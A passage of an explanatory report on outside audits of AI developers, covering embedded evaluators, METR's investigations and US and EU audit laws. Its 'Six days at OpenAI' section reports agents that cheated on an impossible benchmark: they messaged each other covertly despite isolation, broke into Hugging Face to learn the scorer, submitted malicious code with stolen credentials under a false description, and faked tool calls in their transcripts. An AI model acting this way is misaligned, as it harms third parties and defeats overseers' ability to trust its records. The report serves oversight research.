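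Before the tests begin, the laboratory and the auditor could publish the terms of the audit, including who chose the auditor, who is paying, what access the auditor requested and which requests the laboratory refused. They could also state how long the laboratory has to comment on the report and what it may remove. Security sometimes justifies removing a detail, but the auditor should be free to say when it disagrees with a deletion. Readers could then discount a report produced under terms that gave the laboratory too much control, and they would notice if a laboratory dropped an auditor soon after a critical finding. Publishing the terms does little good, however, if customers buy the system anyway.

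A laboratory has less power over any one verifier's conclusions when several examine the same model. In 2024, the American and British government institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they ran "separate but complementary tests". Complementary tests cover more risks, but some tests have to overlap for one institute to catch the other's mistakes. Adding verifiers also increases the cost and the number of people who could leak a secret, so a laboratory might give one verifier deep access and let the others test from the outside. If the others then found a serious fault that the verifier with deep access had not reported, a hospital using the model would have good reason to ask why.

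## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

In 2026, several AI companies let outside evaluators work in their offices and study internal records. An embedded evaluator belongs to another organisation but works inside the developer, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, talk to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

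Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluation on 12 September 2026 and urged its rivals to follow. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. A few days later, Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. A large bank knows more about its risks than any outsider, so an examiner working inside it has a better chance of noticing a dangerous bet before it harms the public. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic uses this argument for its own evaluators but admits the parallel is imperfect.

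Bank examiners get their power from the law. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a leading laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

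Bank examiners usually keep their findings confidential, since the regulator can act on them directly. An embedded evaluator can't order a company to do anything, so its influence depends largely on what it can publish. In 2026, the right to publish without company approval varied by project. METR (2026) disclosed that, in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of an evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. A month earlier, METR had published a report on OpenAI and three other companies without needing approval from any of them.

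### A report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

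METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at which harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

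METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies could not block the report, but they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Each company could also withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information. Suppose five companies join such a project, and the one with the weakest monitoring leaves after reading METR's private report on it. The public report would cover only the four companies with stronger monitoring, and readers would underestimate the risk across the industry. METR could avoid this by publishing the list of participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

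METR is unusually frank that it accepted such terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This dependence affected the project's design and METR's judgement during it. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions.

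It is normal for an evaluator to leave out weak claims, but if it demands stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, its report can be too favourable even if every sentence is true. The lack of comparisons also hurts customers, such as a hospital choosing between two AI laboratories, which would want to know which one monitors its agents better.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, and they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

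The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for roughly 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

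Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two originally planned, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. They concluded that the agents in their collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100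 can support such a figure, because if every message had matched, the 95% upper bound on the missing share would be about 3%.

The three investigators could not have read all this material in the time available. They had perhaps 180 working hours on site between them, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read one of 3 million tokens. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart. It also described the agents' behavior too charitably. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR found no case in which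 the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

The records were not fully reliable either, because the agents had tried to alter them, which auditors usually worry the company will do. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript shows one command but the agent ran another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the message board. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, so agents might have changed or deleted messages before then, though METR considered this unlikely.

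OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI had asked for the question about whether the benchmark itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded several other important questions:

- How did the behaviour arise in training?
- Was it part of a wider pattern?
- How far did the agents penetrate OpenAI's own systems?
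- Would OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs work?

METR had earlier proposed that investigators look for the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. In six days, the investigators established some of those facts but not the causes. They also could not question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

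OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the investigators' private report, and withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR reported no other redactions that were important to its conclusions. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident. This influenced how they wrote and edited their report, though they stand by its substance.

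The evidence is good enough to support the main account of what the agents did, although some details may be wrong. There is almost no evidence on whether OpenAI has prevented a repeat.

In a later pilot, a METR employee and a Redwood employee tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR reported in October that the two testers had found new weaknesses. OpenAI has reportedly fixed them, but no one has independently verified the fixes.

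### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

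METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate came from Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

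Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, so those models' scores alone would hardly justify eleven weeks of work.

Inside access was more useful for studying the causes. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If the pace doubled, that guess implies that without AI it would have been only about 1.2 times the old pace. In informal polls, some employees had estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole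 company to the same degree.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its understanding of the possible obstacles several times during the project and had no confidence in this conclusion. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps readers see where they have to trust its judgement.

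Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. His argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify hiding it from a second evaluator, who could study it under the same confidentiality rules and report whether they agreed with METR.

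Anthropic's interest in the result is hard to judge because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress even if it alarms people who worry about safety. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives clearer evidence that METR could publish unwelcome conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

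### Longer-term arrangements

McCandlish describes the November project as separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, so the project's heavy redactions do not show how the terms for those evaluators will work. Anthropic announced the terms on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) presents them as a way for the company to be accountable without publishing its secrets.

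Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

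Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer colleagues can catch the team's mistakes.

METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterward.

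Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it evaluates. Accenture has many other clients, but Faculty could come to depend heavily on Anthropic.

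OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms appear in thezvi, a newsletter by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The agreement with METR covers reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

| Arrangement | Subject and access | Publication and other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third tier: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices, with near-employee access for six people | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
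| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; redactions open to public dispute |
| Anthropic, first tier: SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
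| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets its own priorities within that run | Narrower than METR's proposal; the companies have not settled the scope of a further assessment of monitoring |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

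Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but because it helps OpenAI's own researchers, it is closer to a first-party check than a third-party one. Mowshowitz likewise thinks it looks like contract work.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test before a release. Apollo could check the records, if its access covers them. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, which might identify her. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment, but not what the employee had said. Requiring corroboration protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that may exist only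 in its employees' memories.

### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to ongoing, employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall well short of that pledge. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four agreements covers the main task Amodei described, which is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls METR's scope extremely narrow but considers the agreements a reasonable first step.

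OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. It says that it developed the rules with the evaluators' input and had to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. It also notes that nobody has yet standardised the norms for this work. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may be meeting its commitments under the accord. But Altman had pledged more, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention his pledge.

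OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It plans a follow-on assessment with Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and giving access to more models. This is some evidence that OpenAI intends to widen access, although a second short project would not provide ongoing access.

Some of the harshest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. They argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that the company has retreated from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

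OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. If they broke reasonable confidentiality rules, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act, because a company that can't protect its secrets can't give evaluators deep access. But if they shared only what the investigation needed, OpenAI punished them for helping with an outside check. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, and the public evidence he presents doesn't settle the question.

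He worries that other employees will now say less to evaluators, which could happen even if the dismissals were fair. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong can't be sure how to avoid the same mistake. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff written rules on what they may tell each evaluator, and by allowing the private interviews that METR has asked all developers to permit. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

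## Audits required by law or promised by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI set the terms on which evaluators enter their offices, and can change those terms. A law could give evaluators access that no company can withdraw. But the laws passed so far usually let the company choose and pay its auditor, and some also let it write much of the standard that the auditor applies.

### Which systems need an outside check in the EU

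The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets them. Whether an outsider takes part depends on what the system is for.

For most of the high-risk uses that the EU AI Act lists, including hiring, education, credit scoring and emergency triage, Article 43 requires providers to assess their own systems. The exception is biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Their providers may still do their own assessment if they have fully applied official EU technical standards. If no such standards exist, or the provider has followed only some of them, it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for such checks.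 Providers of AI in regulated products follow the existing procedure for that product, which for many medical devices involves a notified body.

The hospital's booking agent is probably not high-risk, because it moves appointments and doesn't decide who is eligible for care. It would be high-risk if it also ranked emergency patients by urgency. Even then, the provider could assess it itself, unless the software counted as a medical device that needs outside certification.

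A provider that needs a notified body chooses one and pays its fee. The Act makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one by requiring the provider to declare that it has not applied to another, and by requiring notified bodies to tell each other about refusals. Notified bodies have full access to the training and test data, but can examine the model's parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

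Nobody yet knows how well this will work for the listed uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law simplifying the Act has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Different rules apply to general-purpose models such as the one the hospital's vendor rents. NPR notes that the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, such as from help with biological weapons. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception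 is reasonable because the field is so small, but it gives developers less reason to help the field grow.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to make AI developers hire outside auditors. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of three state laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that neither California nor New York requires this. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

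The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, every year, hire an auditor to check their compliance, starting in 2028. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A hospital using one of these models would therefore learn almost nothing from the audit about leaked records or unequal waiting times.

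The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. A developer could set its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge so high that none of its models would ever reach it. The auditor could criticise this threshold, but the developer would still have followed its own rule.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. These rules are sensible, but they leave in place the main conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed, because the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

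The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act provides no way to settle disagreements about which materials are necessary. But the auditor has to describe the information it reviewed, so a careful reader may notice what is missing.

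Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also explain the redactions as far as secrecy permits. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may not see all the evidence.

A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour, so the embarrassment of a state lawsuit would probably worry it more than the penalty. Only the attorney general can sue, and a bad audit does not by itself stop the company from selling its model.

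Federal law might eventually replace state audit requirements. The Illinois act lets developers follow designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require equivalent independent audits. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes a draft federal bill that would require large developers to hire government-licensed auditors.

### Rules for auditors in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires any company to have an audit. One of them, SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency considers their expertise and conflicts of interest. An approved organisation may charge the companies it assesses at market rates.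 It reports to the state each year on its methods, governance and funding, but need not include its findings about any company.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit the controls that companies need to comply with California law. From 2029, they must register before selling or conducting such audits. To register, auditors submit a description of their services, their procedures and any certificates they hold. Registration does not prove competence, and the state declares that it does not endorse the auditors.

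The law also sets rules of conduct, listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not examine their own work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months. People may not seek a job at the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the law also barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this rule, so an auditor can ask the company for a job right after giving it a favourable report.

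The auditor's report must state what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked access. This would help the hospital, but the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company under audit. The hospital should therefore require a copy in its contract with the vendor. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after a chance to correct the problem.

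California may go further. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at companies with the most powerful systems and whether it should define an adequate audit.

New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents. It does not require audits, so the public has to rely mainly on each company's account of itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that individuals cannot sue over breaches of this law or the Illinois act.

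### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

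The outside auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company that intends to monitor only a tenth of its agents' actions, and does so, would pass. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the companies can choose both. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and the accord says that turning these steps into law may later make sense.

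The wording is loose enough for OpenAI to count its four short pilots as compliance. The accord is still useful because Meta, Nvidia and xAI have now promised outside assessments too, and journalists can ask each company who did them.

| Regime | Who writes the criteria | Who chooses and pays the verifier | What the verifier may see | Who reads the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
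| EU, notified body | Legislators and standards bodies | The provider | Documents and data, with model parameters as a last resort | The provider and public authorities | No certificate and no lawful sale; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, code of practice | The developer, within the code's terms | The developer | Enough of the model and its documentation for the tests | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Fines if the developer has also broken the Act |
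| Illinois | The developer, under ten headings set by law | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California | Mostly auditors, using recognised standards where they exist | The company, if it wants an audit | What the company agrees to show | The company | No set penalty for the company; an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its status |
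| White House accord | The company | The company | What the company agrees to show | A committee of the company's board | No stated penalty |

### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software under its Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

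impact ratio = share of the group selected / share of the most-selected group selected

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Ratios below 0.8 are a common warning sign in American discrimination cases. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied whether employers followed the law. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents and recorded what a job applicant would experience. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

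These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this, roughly, if its output is the only criterion, counts for more than any other, or can overrule a person's conclusion. Employers decide whether their tools meet this definition, and don't have to publish their decision. If a recruiter glances at each candidate's score before deciding, the employer may conclude that the law does not apply.

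A missing report can therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has one that falls outside the definition, or has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may have stopped using theirs or decided that the law did not apply to them. The public sees only the reports that employers chose to publish, so it cannot tell which explanation is right.

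The city did little to check compliance. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller found that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them, so few complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, three-quarters did not reach the right department. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies. Better enforcement would have helped, but outsiders still could not tell which tools the law covered, which is partly why the auditors' findings were only "possible" breaches.

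A better law than New York City's would make every large employer declare whether it uses automated hiring tools and explain any exemption it claims. An employer that filed no declaration would then be breaking the law, and the city could punish false declarations. Illinois partly solves the problem of companies deciding for themselves whether a law covers them, because it uses revenue and computing power to define which AI developers must have an audit. Developers also have to file yearly disclosure statements, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed, which anyone can compare with the published audits. The EU leaves more of the decision to companies. A provider can initially decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, even if its use is on the Act's list, though it has to document its reasons.

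### Whether the law should require audits

The best argument for requiring audits by law is that evaluators have little bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms". He said the law should require outside evaluations and define how extensive they must be. A law could also guarantee evaluators a month's notice to test a model before its release. They often get only 10 to 14 days, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities.

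Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both of the state's new laws, gave Jefferson Public Radio a second reason. Evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. A legal right to return would remove some of this pressure, but only if the company could not replace the evaluator.

Some critics doubt that AI tests are good enough for the law to require them. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. The California Chamber of Commerce argued similarly against a draft of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, and warned that a registry without such standards would create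 distrust.

This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute. Suppose a law required 3,000 test conversations for every medical booking agent. A vendor could comply by rewording a few easy questions, and the legislature might take years to amend the law. But it is a weaker argument against requiring access, disclosure and adequate time, which evaluators will need whichever tests they use. A regulator could specify the tests in guidance that it updates every few months. Illinois names no tests, which avoids obsolete ones but also lets developers choose undemanding ones.

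Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. An engineer may discuss a worrying result openly with an invited researcher but refer a compulsory auditor to a lawyer. Bauer-Kahan fears that voluntary tests can also be done for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent this. Both views are plausible, and New York City's experience suggests that organisations may do little of even the minimum when a mandate is weak. Companies could invite researchers for open-ended work in addition to the compulsory audit.

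Mandatory audits can also create demand for lenient auditors, because many developers will want an audit that is fast and undemanding. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pool the money to pay evaluators, and that evaluators share their results so others can judge the quality of their work. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter proposing that several groups get the same access as a company's own safety staff, along with full editorial control.

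### Legal protection for certified developers

A state could also encourage audits by protecting certified developers in court. California considered this in SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how the protection shrank as the bill changed:

1. In an early version, certification was an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage. A developer that proved its model had a valid certificate at the time of the injury could avoid liability.
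2. A later version created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person could still win, but had to produce evidence against the presumption.
3. The legislature then removed the presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

Suppose a patient sues the laboratory because its model gave the booking agent dangerous medical advice, which the agent passed on. Under the first version, a certificate could have ended her case. Under the second, she might have won by showing that the laboratory had ignored warnings about such advice. Under the enacted law, the court considers the audit along with the other evidence. An audit could help her if the auditor's report had warned the laboratory about this fault and the laboratory had done nothing.

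The argument for stronger protection is that developers need a reward for volunteering to be audited. A developer that pays for an audit gives outsiders access to its secrets and creates a written record of its faults, and competitors can avoid both by not being audited. Protection from lawsuits could be worth far more than the audit costs, so many developers would volunteer. A specialist who has spent months with a model may also be better than a jury at judging whether the developer took enough care. SB 813 as enacted offers much less protection. Developers may still want audits if customers or insurers demand them, but the law gives them little other reason to apply.

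However, stronger protection also makes a lenient certifier more valuable. Suppose a strict certifier charges $1 million and passes 60% of models, while a lenient one charges $300,000 and passes 95%. The developer's expected gain is:

chance of passing × value of the certificate − fee

If the certificate brings in $2 million of extra sales, the developer expects to gain $0.2 million from the strict certifier and $1.6 million from the lenient one. If it also saves the developer $20 million in damages, the expected gains rise to $12.2 million and $20.6 million. The lenient certifier's advantage grows from $1.4 million to $8.4 million, and injured people lose the compensation that the developer saves.

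Protection could also give developers less reason to fix problems after certification. An early version of SB 813 partly addressed this by requiring certifiers to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. But a certifier that depends on the developer's fees may be slow to do so, and a fault may injure people before anyone reports it.

If a state offers protection, it should limit it to the version of the model and the kinds of harm that the auditor examined. An audit of whether a model helps with biological weapons should not protect the developer if the model gives patients the wrong dose. The developer should also lose the protection if it hid evidence from the auditor or failed to act on a warning. It would be safer if someone other than the developer chose the auditor. Until a state has such rules, treating an audit as one piece of evidence, as California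 does, is better than treating it as conclusive.

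## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose the hospital's booking agent tells a man that his former wife has an appointment at the fertility clinic. She wants to know who is responsible. The hospital bought the agent, the vendor built it, the AI lab trained its model and the auditor passed it, so each can blame another.

### Accountability, blame and liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a company's board or a customer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A hospital that posts an apology on its website but refuses to take questions has not been accountable in this sense.

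Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually depends on what people knew and could control. Legal liability concerns who must pay compensation or a penalty. A programmer who noticed a fault and kept quiet deserves blame even if nobody ever identifies her. The hospital may owe the woman compensation even if its managers took every reasonable care, just as employers often pay for their employees' mistakes. The managers may also have to explain their actions to a privacy regulator, even if it then finds nothing to punish.

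The AI agent can't be the actor in Bovens's sense. It can produce only an unreliable explanation on request, and fining or dismissing it wouldn't compensate the patient.

### The problem of many hands

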